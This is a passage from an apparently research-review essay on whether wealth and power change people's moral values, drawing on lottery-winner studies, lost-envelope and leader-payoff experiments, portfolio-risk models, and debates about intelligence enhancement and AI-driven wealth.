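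Winners might also break the law more often but avoid conviction by hiring better lawyers. The researchers tested this by looking at who became a suspect, since lawyers have less influence at that stage. Winning $100,000 lowered the estimated risk of becoming a suspect by 0.26 points, which isn't statistically significant, so there is no sign of hidden offending. But the Swedish register leaves out fines that the police issue for minor offences, and no register records lies or broken promises. The survey of Swedish winners' moral views covers some of this behaviour, including fare dodging, and also found no detectable change in those views.

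### Winners' children

Growing up with more money could affect people's values more than receiving it at 50, so Cesarini and colleagues also studied children whose parents won before they turned 18. In Sweden, about 12 percent of these children had a conviction within ten years of the win, or of turning 15 if that came later. A parental win of $100,000 raised this by an estimated 0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.50. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether money explains why children of poorer parents commit more crime.

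The American data cover 5.1 million children, of whom 1.27 percent went to prison between the ages of 15 and 25. The estimated effect of $100,000 in lottery winnings was 0.02 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.04. Children whose parents earn 10 percent more are 0.06 to 0.07 points less likely to go to prison, but the lottery results rule out a reduction of more than 0.04 points from the money itself. They also rule out an increase of more than about 0.10 points, so they give little support to the idea that a family windfall spoils children and leads them to prison.

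### Whether richer people are less honest

*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known evidence that wealth is associated with bad behaviour. In two of its seven studies, upper-class drivers were more likely to break traffic laws. In laboratory studies, upper-class participants were more likely to take valued goods from others, lie in a negotiation and cheat.

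Even if these differences are real, they don't show that money made anyone dishonest, because class was not randomly assigned. Some people may have become rich because they were willing to cheat.

Psychologists have tried to get around this by making people feel rich. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2016), psychologists who had run such experiments reported that even poor people acted more selfishly when they felt wealthier than others. They suggested that people who compare themselves with someone worse off come to believe they are more important and more deserving. These experiments briefly made participants feel richer without changing their actual wealth. Lottery winners do become richer than many people around them, yet Norwegian winners gave more to charity, and Swedish winners, if anything, came to credit luck more. Winners may still feel more important for a short time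 after a win, since the Swedish survey came years later and would have missed this.

The original differences have also been hard to reproduce. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* reports two larger repeats of the driving studies, with plans published in advance, and finds no evidence that people of higher status behaved worse. In *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, researchers asked people to imagine a negotiation in which they could deceive the other side. In most samples, people from higher classes were less likely to act unethically.

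### Misdelivered envelopes

People may behave better when they know researchers are watching, so Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, tested honesty without telling the participants. They put envelopes addressed to someone else through the doors of 180 rich households (average wealth about €2.5 million) and 180 poor ones (about €27,000) in a Dutch city.

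Each envelope was partly see-through and held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson. It also held either a banknote, which anyone could spend, or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use. The table gives the percentage of envelopes that households returned.

| Contents | Rich households | Poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 77 | 28 |
| Bank-transfer card | 86 | 48 |

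Rich households returned far more envelopes of both kinds, but poor people could return fewer without caring less about the grandson. Suppose two people each place a value of 5 on his getting his money and a value of 2 on avoiding the nuisance of posting the letter. The banknote is worth 1 to the rich person and 4 to the poor one. The rich person gives up 3 in total by returning it, which is less than 5, so he posts the letter. The poor person would give up 6, so she keeps the money. Neither can spend the card, so returning it means giving up only 2, and they both post it.

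The results partly fit this example. Swapping the card for a banknote lowered the return rate by 20 percentage points among poor households and 9 among rich ones, though the difference between these drops isn't statistically significant. The return rate among poor households also fell by about 8 percentage points for each week since the last payday, while rich households showed no such trend. People's values are unlikely to worsen every month as their wages run out, so financial pressure is a better explanation.

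Need doesn't clearly explain the whole difference. After adjusting for payday and the distance to a mailbox, Andreoni and colleagues still found that rich households were 31 points more likely to return an envelope with a card. An earlier version, *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor* (2017), concluded that rich and poor people cared equally about others once it accounted for the pressures of poverty and each person's need for the money. Neither version supports the claim that the rich are more selfish.

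This experiment can't show what money does to people either, because the researchers randomly assigned the envelopes but not the households' wealth. Education may account for some of the remaining difference. In *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, another experiment with lost letters, return rates varied with the education and occupations of people in the area, but not consistently with their economic resources.

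### Why winners keep less of their savings in stocks

Investment records clearly show that a windfall can change what people do, though their preferences may stay the same. Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences*, studied Swedish households that already owned stocks or mutual funds before a draw between 2000 and 2007. On average, these households kept about 41 percent of their financial savings in these risky assets. Winning $100,000 lowered this share by 4.8 percentage points in the year of the win (standard error 0.6), and it stayed lower for at least four years.

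Economists often use the risky share to measure how much risk people are willing to take. By that measure, winners became more cautious. But most people expect to live on future earnings as well as savings, and those earnings are usually safer than stocks and can't be sold.

Suppose a woman has savings of 100 and future earnings worth 400, and always keeps 10 percent of the total in stocks. Her total is 500, so she holds 50 in stocks, which is half of her savings. She then wins 100. Her total rises to 600 and she holds 60 in stocks, but that is only 30 percent of her savings, which are now 200. She owns more stocks than before, and her attitude to risk is the same.

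Briggs and colleagues derive this from a standard model of investment. If we ignore any link between wages and the stock market, the model gives

risky share = k × (1 + H ÷ W)

where k is the share of her total resources she is willing to put at risk, H is the value of her future earnings and W is her savings. A prize raises W, so the risky share falls even though k stays the same.

The formula also predicts that winners who receive their prize in monthly instalments should do the opposite. Instalments resemble future wages, so they raise H and leave W alone at first:

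| | Savings | Future income | Amount in stocks | Risky share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the win | 100 | 400 | 50 | 50% |
| After a lump sum of 100 | 200 | 400 | 60 | 30% |
| After instalments worth 100 | 100 | 500 | 60 | 60% |

The Triss scratch-card lottery pays some prizes as lump sums and others in instalments, so Briggs and colleagues could compare the two. Lump sums lowered the risky share of winners' portfolios, while instalments left it the same or slightly higher in most years. The difference was clear at the end of the year of the win and one year after that, but the estimates for subsequent years are too imprecise to compare. If getting richer had simply made people more cautious, winners of instalments should have moved out of stocks too.

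Winners seem to have chosen safer investments deliberately, rather than leaving the money in the bank because they never got round to investing it. At the end of December in the year of the win, $24 of every $100 won was still in bank accounts, but in later years this fell to between $8 and $12. Winners had moved much of the rest into bonds and other low-risk funds.

However, constant attitudes to risk don't explain the size of the change. When Briggs and colleagues simulated Swedish households with constant attitudes, winning $100,000 lowered the risky share by 10.9 percentage points, more than twice the real figure. Real winners therefore kept more in stocks than the simulated households did.

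The simulation came much closer, at 5.2 points, when the researchers assumed that people also have spending habits they need to keep up. In a simple version of this model, someone first sets aside enough safe savings, X, to cover her usual spending. Ignoring interest, her risky share is then

k × (1 + H ÷ W) × (1 − X ÷ W)

If X is 20 and k is 12.5 percent, the woman in the example again starts with half of her savings in stocks. After winning 100, she keeps about 34 percent in stocks instead of 30. She can take somewhat more risk because a loss is less likely to threaten the life she is used to, although she cares about that life as much as before.

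Winners might instead have become more willing to take risks, which would also make the fall smaller than a fixed k predicts. Homeowners provide some evidence for the first explanation, because a house commits them to regular spending much as a habit does. Their risky share fell by 4.9 points per $100,000, compared with 8.8 points among people who didn't own a home, though the difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

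## How far the results reach beyond the prizes studied

Lottery studies from different countries agree on most questions about values. Where they disagree, it is usually because researchers measured the change differently, measured it at different times after the win or studied different kinds of windfall. But most of the winners gained less than $1 million. Even a precise result at that scale does not rule out large changes in people who gain $10 million, and it is poor evidence about people who gain power over others or much greater mental ability.

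### Where the studies agree and conflict

The results are most consistent on taxes. Winners in Sweden, the United States and Ethiopia all turned against taxes that they or their heirs might have to pay, while their general attitudes to inequality hardly changed. Their windfalls ranged from modest cash prizes to mortgaged homes and fortunes of several million dollars. Because the pattern recurs in such different settings, it probably isn't an accident of one survey.

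Other results conflict, for a variety of reasons:

| Conflict | Most likely reason |
|---|---|
| British winners moved much further right per dollar than Swedish or American ones | Small prizes and no record of how much people gambled |
| Norwegian winners voted more, but Swedish winners did not | Time between the win and the election |
| Dutch winners were no happier, but Swedish winners were more satisfied | A small Dutch sample and a different question |
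| Americans cut back on work more than Swedes | About half is measurement, the rest differences between the countries |
| Ethiopian winners gave luck less weight, but Swedish winners did not | The kind of windfall |

The last conflict is the hardest to explain. Time since the win might contribute, because the Ethiopian team planned its interviews for about four years after the draw, while the Swedes had won 5 to 22 years earlier. If self-serving beliefs fade, the more recent Swedish winners should still show traces of them. Brännlund and colleagues found that people who had won since 2005 leaned slightly towards luck, by 0.015 SD per $100,000, but the confidence interval includes a shift of up to 0.038 SD away from luck. For a prize worth as much to a Swede as the apartments were to Ethiopians, the largest such shift would be about 0.15 SD. Time could still matter, though the Ethiopians'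 mortgages remain the simpler explanation.

Winners' opposition to capital taxes seems to fade, but Lindqvist and colleagues found that their extra life satisfaction does not, so no single adjustment for time would work for both.

Golosov and colleagues warn economists against using a wealth effect measured in one country in a model of another. The warning matters even more for moral views, since only the Swedish survey asked winners about them directly. In that survey, 3,180 people answered seven questions. The Swedish state pays for most healthcare and education, so a prize may have a larger effect in a country where some families can't otherwise afford to take a child to the doctor.

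### Scaling up from $100,000

The Swedish estimate for moral views is very precise, but only for a prize of about $100,000. The simplest way to apply it to a larger prize, L, is to assume that the effect grows in proportion:

effect of L = effect of $100,000 × (L ÷ $100,000)

A more cautious assumption is that the effect depends on the logarithm of lifetime resources. For a household that expects $1.37 million over its remaining years, this gives

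effect of L = effect of $100,000 × ln(1 + L ÷ $1.37 million) ÷ ln(1 + $0.1 million ÷ $1.37 million)

The table shows the results of both formulas in standard deviations. The columns for moral views give the confidence interval, and the columns for views on capital taxes give the best estimate.

| Prize | Moral views, proportional | Moral views, logarithmic | Tax views, proportional | Tax views, logarithmic |
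|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | −0.024 to 0.034 | −0.024 to 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| $1 million | −0.24 to 0.34 | −0.19 to 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| $10 million | −2.4 to 3.4 | −0.7 to 1.0 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| $100 million | −24 to 34 | −1.5 to 2.1 | 44 | 2.7 |

If the effect of a win is proportional to its size, results that rule out nearly any change in moral views at $100,000 rule out almost nothing at $10 million. At the upper limit of the estimated effect, a $100,000 prize would move a typical winner from the 50th percentile to the 51st in how self-serving her views are, and a $1 million prize would move her to the 63rd. After a $10 million prize, her views could be more self-serving than those of all but about one person in 3,000, or less self-serving than those of 99 percent of people.

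The tax estimates show that the effect can't stay proportional to the size of the prize. Brännlund and colleagues calculate that, if it did, a prize of $2.3 million would move the average left-wing supporter's view of capital taxes to that of the average right-wing supporter. A $10 million prize would move the same winner more than four times as far. The survey couldn't record such a change, because on a five-point question with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, someone who starts in the middle can move at most 1.7 SD. Her actual view could still become far stronger than the scale can record.

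The logarithmic formula gives less absurd results, but the Swedish finding still isn't evidence of stability at $10 million, because the formula's upper limit of 1.0 SD would move a typical winner to the 84th percentile.

We can't tell from the data which formula is better. When the Swedish researchers grouped prizes by size, opposition to capital taxes rose roughly in a straight line as prizes grew. The American results on the estate tax suggest that each extra dollar has less effect once prizes reach the millions. The logarithmic curve would fit both results, because it is nearly straight below about $500,000 and flattens above that.

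Swedish winners with above-average incomes seem to have responded more than those with below-average incomes, the reverse of what we would expect if money matters less to people who already have it. For each $100,000 won, the richer group placed themselves 0.044 SD further right and their moral views became 0.023 SD more self-serving. The poorer group moved 0.013 SD to the left and their moral views became 0.018 SD less self-serving. The differences between the groups are statistically significant (p = 0.009 and 0.036), but they come from 35 comparisons between different kinds of winners, so chance may explain them.

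Both formulas also assume that the effect changes smoothly with the size of the prize. A man with $500,000 may still need the goodwill of his boss, his landlord and the sister who minds his children. With $10 million he might need none of them, and he could start to treat people differently at about the point where he no longer depends on them. A curve fitted only to smaller prizes would not show where that change happens.

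### The shortage of very large prizes

The Swedish survey depends heavily on a few people even for prizes below $1 million. When Brännlund and colleagues left out prizes above about $580,000, they lost only 96 of the people who had answered the moral questions, but the standard error rose from 0.015 to 0.027. Because the information in an estimate is proportional to 1 divided by the standard error squared, those 96 people supplied about

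1 − (0.015 ÷ 0.027)² = 0.69

or roughly two thirds of all the information about how money affects moral views.

Most of the biggest winners did not receive their prize all at once. Of the 95 respondents whose prizes were worth more than $600,000, 71 received monthly instalments, including seven of the eight whose prizes were worth more than $1 million. Even the largest instalments were enough to live well on without a job, but not enough to buy a newspaper company or pay for a national political campaign.

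Jackpots can be much larger than the prizes studied. One Mega Millions jackpot of $970 million, mentioned in a TIME article about the Swedish wellbeing research, was about three and a half times the combined winnings of everyone in the Swedish survey. Some American studies include prizes of $10 million or more, but their questions were about work or economic policy. No systematic study appears to have measured the moral views of people who won tens of millions of dollars.

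The best substitute is what winners say about themselves. Innovations Report's *Lottery winners do not want their winnings to change them* describes research by Anna Hedenus of the University of Gothenburg, who surveyed 420 Swedish winners and interviewed 14. Most said they went on living normally and spent carefully, and they often explained this by saying that they were who they were. This is weak evidence of stability, because a winner whose values had changed might say the same. But if winners work at staying the same, some of their stability may depend on that effort. Someone who wins $300,000 can keep it quiet and go back to work, which is much harder after a public win of $300 million.

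Press stories about jackpot winners are even less reliable. In *The Good, the Bad and the Unhappy*, Binde analysed more than 2,000 Swedish newspaper articles about big gambling wins and found that they kept returning to a few old themes, including wealth as a test of morals and character. A winner who ruins himself or gives everything away makes a better story than one who spends the money on home repairs, so a collection of such stories can't show how common either outcome is.

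### Money, power and mental ability

The morning after a lottery win, a person has the same intelligence, temperament and friends. The police can still arrest him, and his colleagues still tell him when he is wrong. Economists like to study lotteries because a prize changes little besides wealth. But this is a weakness when predicting what much greater capability would do to people's values, because the things a prize leaves unchanged may be what keeps those values steady.

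Lottery studies provide almost no evidence about how power affects people's values or beliefs. Swedish winners were no more likely to stand for office, so few seem to have turned their money into power. Unlike money, which buys what people are willing to sell, power can get things from people who would rather refuse. A person with power over others' careers may also hear fewer objections, so his beliefs could drift even if his values didn't. Experiments that give people power at random are a better guide to these effects.

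Prizes also run out, while people in authority can use their power to gain more. Suppose great wealth or power makes someone's moral views 0.02 SD more self-serving each year. The views of a winner who spent her prize in ten years would shift by at most 0.2 SD, but those of a ruler who held office for 40 years would shift by 0.8 SD.

Greater mental ability could change how a person arrives at values. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen works on human intelligence amplification, making people much more intelligent, for example by selecting or editing the genes of future children. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay on whether such people would raise or lower the danger from advanced AI, Benson-Tilsen argues that values depend on understanding and that good judgement is a hard mental task. More intelligent people might therefore reach better values.

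Suppose a man prefers cheap chicken to better conditions for chickens until he learns how the birds live. His beliefs about the outcomes have changed, but his values may not have. A far more intelligent man might learn thousands of such things and end up with priorities his old friends would not recognise. He could also think of outcomes he had never ranked before, so that almost everything he wanted was new to him even though his ranking of the old outcomes stayed the same.

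A cleverer person might also be better at justifying what suits him. Suppose he looks only for arguments that he deserves more than other people, and each one he finds has a 5 percent chance of persuading him. The chance that at least one of n arguments succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance is 23 percent if he can think of five arguments and 92 percent if he can think of fifty. The danger comes from searching on only one side, and a better mind might make a person safer if he looked just as hard for objections.

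Benson-Tilsen accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks there are limits. People easily talk themselves out of worrying about something distant and abstract, yet they rarely jump off a roof believing they can fly. Better understanding makes distant dangers feel more concrete, so it should make self-deception about them harder. This argument is reasonable for facts, because some factual mistakes hurt the people who make them. It is weaker for values, because a person who decides that his own comfort matters more than other people's doesn't suffer a comparable harm.

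*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues more optimistically that people can steer how their values change because they can observe their own minds. On this view, "value stability scales with introspection," and enhanced people would have more control than anyone has today. But the essay concedes that people don't usually try to steer their values. People also promised more from a possible prize than winners gave, which suggests that ordinary introspection is a poor guide to what someone will do even a few moments later. Better control would help only people who wanted to keep their values, since someone who found his conscience inconvenient could use the same skill to weaken it.

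Intelligence might also grow without the traits that make it safe. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen considers increases of 30 to 50 IQ points and excludes kindness, agreeableness and conscientiousness from the definition of intelligence. A reader objected that people would become more capable but not necessarily wiser. In the same discussion, Benson-Tilsen suggested that wisdom and deep empathy need other rare traits as well as mental ability, and that it takes a lot of intelligence to make up for lacking those traits. Both agree that intelligence alone does not guarantee good values, but they differ over how much it helps.

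Genetic enhancement would raise a different question about stability, because a child born with unusual intelligence has no earlier, unenhanced values to keep. A lottery winner was already an adult with settled habits before she won. Brännlund and colleagues cite research showing that political values tend to form in adolescence and become hard to change afterwards. The closest lottery evidence to this genetic case concerns winners' children, but it covers outcomes such as voting and imprisonment, which reveal little about what those children care about.

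### Rare individuals

An average close to zero can hide a few people who change a great deal. Suppose that winning $100,000 has no effect on 99 people in 100 but makes the other one's moral views 3 SD more self-serving. The average shift is

0.01 × 3 = 0.03 SD

which is inside the Swedish confidence interval. About seven of the 662 people in the survey who won more than $100,000 would have changed drastically, and the main estimate could look exactly as it does.

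Checking whether big winners' answers are more spread out would not reliably reveal such people, because the seven would raise the standard deviation of the moral score by only about 4 percent, and chance alone can move it by 5 percent in a group of 662 people. Brännlund and colleagues ran a related check, counting how many people gave at least each possible score on each of the moral questions, and found almost no effects. This makes it unlikely that many winners moved to the extremes, but the check could easily miss seven people.

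If 1 percent of people change for the worse when they become powerful, how much they matter depends on who else has the same power. If a million people become equally powerful, the 10,000 who change for the worse face 990,000 who don't. If one person becomes far more powerful than everyone else, there is a 1 percent chance that he changes for the worse and nobody can stop him. With ten such people, the chance that at least one of them changes for the worse is nearly 10 percent.

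Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point about technologies that empower their users. If only a few people have access, a minority with bad aims might seize the technology and escape society's control, or those who already have it might start to behave badly. Wide access strengthens the majority who would restrain such people. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, partly because restricting it seems impractical and morally fraught.

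Lotteries can test only whether people begin to behave badly once they gain money, because a random draw doesn't favour the ambitious or ruthless. Outside a lottery, the people who gain great capability may be the ones who wanted it most, and they could be unusual from the start.

### What carries over, and what to study next

The results count against the idea that every increase in wealth corrupts people a little. If it did, prizes worth several years' pay should have changed moral views, giving or crime more clearly. If much greater capability does change people's values, the cause is probably something these prizes didn't provide, such as freedom from criticism or no longer needing anyone's help. The finding that people turn against taxes they would have to pay is more likely to hold for bigger fortunes, because it already appears among Americans who won millions. The survey rules out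 all but small changes in moral views, but only for prizes like the ones it covered.

A study of jackpot winners would not have to be large to improve on this. Suppose researchers gave the Swedish moral questions to 200 people who had won about $1 million and 200 who had won about $10 million in the same lotteries. The standard error of the difference would be

√(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1 SD

so the researchers would know the effect of the extra $9 million to within about 0.2 SD either way. That is far more precise than the range of −0.7 to 1.0 SD that the logarithmic formula allows for a $10 million prize. Finding 400 such winners would probably take several countries' lotteries, and persuading them to reply would be harder.

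Comparing two groups of winners would still show only the average change. To find the rare person who changes drastically, researchers need to know what each winner thought before the draw. The Swedish Kombi lottery had about 500,000 players and awarded about 36 prizes a year of at least a million kronor, so researchers would have to question roughly 14,000 players in advance for every big winner in the following year. Asking winners' siblings and old friends whether the winner had changed would be cheaper, but people who expect money to spoil someone may see changes that never happened.

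## Whether power changes people or reveals them

Someone who abuses power after years of behaving well may have had the same motives all along and lacked the chance to act on them, though people usually say that power corrupted them. If the motives were already there, the person's values were stable, but their earlier behaviour was a poor guide to what they would do later. In experiments that give people power at random, many take more for themselves, mainly when they have a more tempting way to do it. This could happen without any change in values, although a few results are hard to explain that way.

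### What people would do with far more wealth

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the long-term risks of AI, asked why people say that power corrupts and not that it reveals. Dai's main example was Mao Zedong, whom some people thought a sincere idealist when he was young. The early Chinese Communist Party also seemed eager to learn about democracy from the West, but both later abused their power on an enormous scale. Dai suggested that altruism is a mask that humans evolved to wear while it is useful and take off once they have enough power to do without it. In Dai's fuller version, genes supply a range of possible moral values and each culture encourages some of them, so ambitious people in a culture that admires altruism act altruistically while they are gaining power.

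Mao's career fits this account, but it fits others too. He may have cared about people when he was young and stopped caring after decades of flattery, which would be a change in values. Or he may have kept believing, wrongly, that his policies would lead to a better society. People who win civil wars also aren't a random sample, so we may learn little from his case about what most people would do.

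Other participants raised more general objections. One asked how society could be stable if nearly everyone would harm others for gain and everyone knew it. A supporter of Dai's view could answer that few people ever have enough power to ignore the law and their neighbours' opinions. Another participant pointed out that Caesar rose by organising violence rather than through kindness, so altruism may have little to do with gaining power.

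Dai had earlier been more hopeful in an exchange about the wealth that advanced AI could bring. Barnett (2023), in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, argued that AIs that do what their users want would in effect make existing people much richer, and that people would spend most of the money on themselves, their families and their friends. The typical American household spent only about 3 percent of its budget on gifts and charity in 2019. Most people also eat meat, though many privately dislike the suffering it causes. Barnett doesn't consider most people evil, and thinks the harm they do is mostly a side effect of getting what they want or a result of not caring enough to help.

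Dai replied that selfish wants should run out, since a person who owned a large part of a solar system could presumably meet 99 percent of them with less than 1 percent of it. The rest would go to moral aims, which can absorb any amount. Barnett accepted that the question isn't settled, but answered that people are far richer than their ancestors and don't obviously give away a larger share of their income. In Dai's view, most people haven't yet run out of things to buy. Dai has since become more pessimistic, partly from learning more about Chinese history and politics.

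### Two models of giving

Neither Dai's hope nor Barnett's doubt requires anyone's values to change. They disagree about what people's existing values imply at levels of wealth that hardly anyone has reached. Suppose a woman divides her yearly resources between her own spending, c, and giving, g, both in dollars, so as to maximise

log(c) + g/100,000

Like the woman in the $10,000 gift example, she keeps everything until her own spending reaches a certain level, here $100,000, and gives away the rest.

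Her neighbour maximises

log(c) + 0.05 log(g)

His best gift is 4.8 percent of his resources, however rich he becomes. The earlier formula for the Ethiopian winners' donations also gave a share that stayed constant as wealth grew.

| Yearly resources | She gives | Her share | He gives | His share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $0 | 0% | $2,381 | 4.8% |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | 50% | $9,524 | 4.8% |
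| $1 million | $900,000 | 90% | $47,619 | 4.8% |

Suppose that neither a man's values nor a woman's change as they become richer. He looks more generous when each has $50,000, but she gives about 19 times as much as he does when each has $1 million. Watching people on ordinary incomes could therefore lead us to pick the wrong person to trust with a fortune.

The Ethiopian housing winners gave no larger a share of their income than the losers did, which fits his formula better than hers. Under her formula, anyone who already donates would give away an entire cash prize, but Swedish winners still had most of their prize money at the end of the year.

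Norwegian winners don't quite fit either formula. Some began to donate only after a large win, whereas his formula has everyone giving something, and donors gave a larger share of their income than before. A small change to his formula can produce both results:

log(c) + 0.05 log(g + 2,500)

The 2,500 stands for help the cause gets from others, which makes a donor's first few dollars less important. Someone with these values gives nothing on $50,000, 0.8 percent of $60,000, 4.5 percent of $1 million, and never more than 4.8 percent of any amount. The rise in Norwegian donations is weak support for Dai's hope, because the share people give may rise with wealth at first and then level off at a few percent.

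The lottery results don't refute the hope either. A person could give 5 percent until she is spending $10 million a year on herself, then give away nearly everything above that. No lottery study so far could distinguish her from someone who would keep giving 5 percent however rich she became.

Barnett's comparison with earlier centuries has the same weakness. If selfish wants run out only at $100,000 a year or more, most people don't earn that much, so we shouldn't expect a surge in charity yet. Counting only charity also omits the help that people in rich countries pay for through taxes, though voters who support those taxes often expect to benefit from them.

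### Keeping up with richer neighbours

Dai's remaining worry about selfish wants was positional goods, which people want because they place the owner above others. If everyone else gets richer too, the demand for such goods may never run out. To see how this changes the first model, suppose the woman now maximises

log(c − bC) + g/100,000

where C is what the people around her spend and b is how closely she has to match them before her own spending gives her any satisfaction. She now spends 100,000 + bC on herself before she gives anything away.

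Suppose b is 0.9. If she alone has $1 million and everyone around her spends $50,000, she needs $45,000 to keep up, spends another $100,000 on herself and gives away the remaining $855,000. But if everyone has $1 million and the same values, each person needs $900,000 to keep up, spends the other $100,000 on themselves and gives nothing away.

When everyone is equally rich, selfish wants run out at

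100,000 ÷ (1 − b)

This is $200,000 if b is 0.5 and $10 million if b is 0.99. If b is 1, they never run out. Competition for status therefore delays when people start giving, but prevents giving only if people care about nothing but their position.

A lottery win makes one household rich but not its neighbours. Winners may therefore be more generous than they would be if AI made everybody rich at once. Some households bought cars after a neighbour won the Dutch lottery, which suggests that people care about how their wealth compares with their neighbours', at least when buying cars.

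Some spending on status transfers money without using up resources. A man who outbids his neighbour for the best house on a lake passes his money to the seller, who may give it away. Building a taller tower than his neighbour's, however, uses up steel and labour.

### How much billionaires give

Billionaires are the closest thing to a test of whether selfish wants run out, since they can buy almost anything they want and still have plenty of money left. Dai is fairly confident that they consume a much smaller share of their income than the average person. One reader guessed that they give away about 10 percent of their income, and Barnett replied that this would still make them mostly selfish.

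A billionaire can spend a small share of his income on himself and also give away a small share, because he can reinvest the rest. Suppose a man has $1 billion that earns 5 percent, or $50 million a year. He spends $10 million on himself, gives away $5 million and reinvests $35 million. He looks unselfish because he consumes only a fifth of his income, but he also gives away only a tenth, which looks selfish. We can't judge what he cares about without knowing why he keeps the rest. He may intend to leave it to charity or to his children, or he may enjoy controlling a large company.

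Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, promise at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The man in the example could sign it sincerely and still get richer every year, since his fortune doubles in about 20 years. The amount signatories have given so far may therefore understate their generosity, but the amount they have promised may overstate it, because the pledge isn't legally binding.

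Even perfect records of billionaires' giving would not show what wealth does to people, because people don't become billionaires at random. Billionaires who publicly pledge to give probably differ from those who refuse. Large gifts also bring tax relief and praise, so they can appeal to people who care little about the cause.

Many more studies compare ordinary people, though they have the same problem. *Social class and prosociality* (2025) combines 1,106 results from 471 studies. One theory predicts that poorer people help others more because they may soon need help themselves, and another that richer people help more because they can afford to. People with higher incomes were slightly more helpful, with a correlation of about 0.06. This doesn't support the idea that people lose their altruism as they grow richer, though few of the people studied were rich enough to stop needing others.

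### Giving students power over each other's pay

To find out what power does, researchers have to give it to people at random, as a lottery does with money. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with 478 business students in Switzerland. They made 162 of them leaders, who each chose how much to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders had either one follower or three, and could choose from either the first three options below or all four. The figures are points, which the students exchanged for money.

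| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial | 370 | 10 | 130 |

Under both antisocial options, the followers lose 6 points in total for every 5 the leader gains. The researchers estimated that 39 percent of leaders with one follower and three options would choose an antisocial one. The estimate rose to 61 percent for leaders with three followers, 59 percent for those with the fourth option and 78 percent for those with both.

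Leaders could have responded like this without any change in values. When a leader with one follower gains 50 points, that follower loses 60, but with three followers, each loses only 20, as Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge. A leader might mind large individual losses much more than small ones. If her guilt, measured in points, is 0.02 times the square of each follower's loss, added across followers, then taking 60 points from one person produces 72 points of guilt (0.02 × 3,600), so she refuses a gain of 50. Taking 20 from each of three people produces only 24 (3 × 0.02 × 400), so she accepts.

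The fourth option could work similarly. If a leader feels 80 points' worth of guilt whenever he cheats his followers, however much he takes, he will turn down 50 points and accept 150 without any change in his values.

### Testing whether rankings stayed the same

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 149 leaders at another European university. This time, having more followers did not make leaders more selfish, but having the fourth option did. That effect was no longer significant when the researchers included 14 people they had excluded because their sessions were too small to keep everyone anonymous.

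The choices in this experiment also test stability directly. If a leader's ranking of the options stays the same, adding a fourth may lead her to choose it, but it can't make her switch among the first three. So none of the first three should become more popular. The table gives the percentage of leaders who chose each option.

| Option | With three options (76 leaders) | With four options (73 leaders) |
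|---|---|---|
| Default or prosocial | 75 | 49 |
| Antisocial | 25 | 29 |
| Very antisocial | not available | 22 |

The antisocial option became about 4 percentage points more popular, but the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so this could easily be chance. If the increase is real, it is odd, because we would expect many of the leaders willing to take 50 points from their followers' pay to take 150 when they could. If they did, other leaders must have replaced them by moving from a fair option to the antisocial one, perhaps because it now looked moderate beside the worst choice. Those leaders would have reversed their ranking of two outcomes merely because a third was available, which people with stable values would not do. A larger experiment could show whether this happens.

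Giurge and colleagues also found a sign that power affects how people think about morality. Leaders had held power for only a few minutes, and hadn't yet chosen the payouts, when they read three moral dilemmas and ranked the considerations that mattered most to them. Leaders with three followers put less weight on general principles such as justice than leaders with one did, by nearly half a standard deviation. But having more followers had no clear effect on how selfishly leaders behaved. The extra option did affect how selfishly they behaved, but it had no clear effect on their moral reasoning. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that power makes people selfish by changing their moral reasoning.

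### Leaders who broke their own rule

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked students what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent chose the antisocial option, and the researchers told everyone the result. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each, in three stages. All began with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and in the third they got a very antisocial option.

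Most leaders had said that a responsible leader would choose one of the fair options. Among the leaders who said this, 81 percent of those with extra power and 53 percent of those without it took an antisocial option at least once in the last two stages. Extra power made leaders more likely to break the rule they had endorsed, but most leaders without it broke the rule too. Many students' stated ideals had evidently never matched what they would do when their own money was at stake, and even a small amount of power was enough to reveal this.

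The timing also suggests that temptation mattered more than having people to command. At the start, a leader with extra power had an estimated 20 percent probability of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage. This rose to 25 percent with more followers and 39 percent with the new option, but only the second rise was clearly more than chance. Among the other leaders, the probability stayed at around 14 percent throughout.

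If power only reveals character, we might expect it to separate honest people from dishonest ones. Students who scored higher on a personality test of honesty behaved better at the start, but extra power worsened their behavior about as much as everyone else's. Leaders with high testosterone responded more strongly to power, but the researchers measured testosterone rather than assigning it, so other differences between people may explain the link.

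DeCelles and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), found that the effect of power depended on a person's character. They surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment, measuring moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's view of themselves. People who felt powerful acted more selfishly if their moral identity was weak and less selfishly if it was strong. Feeling powerful also seemed to make people with a strong moral identity notice moral issues more and those with a weak one notice them less.

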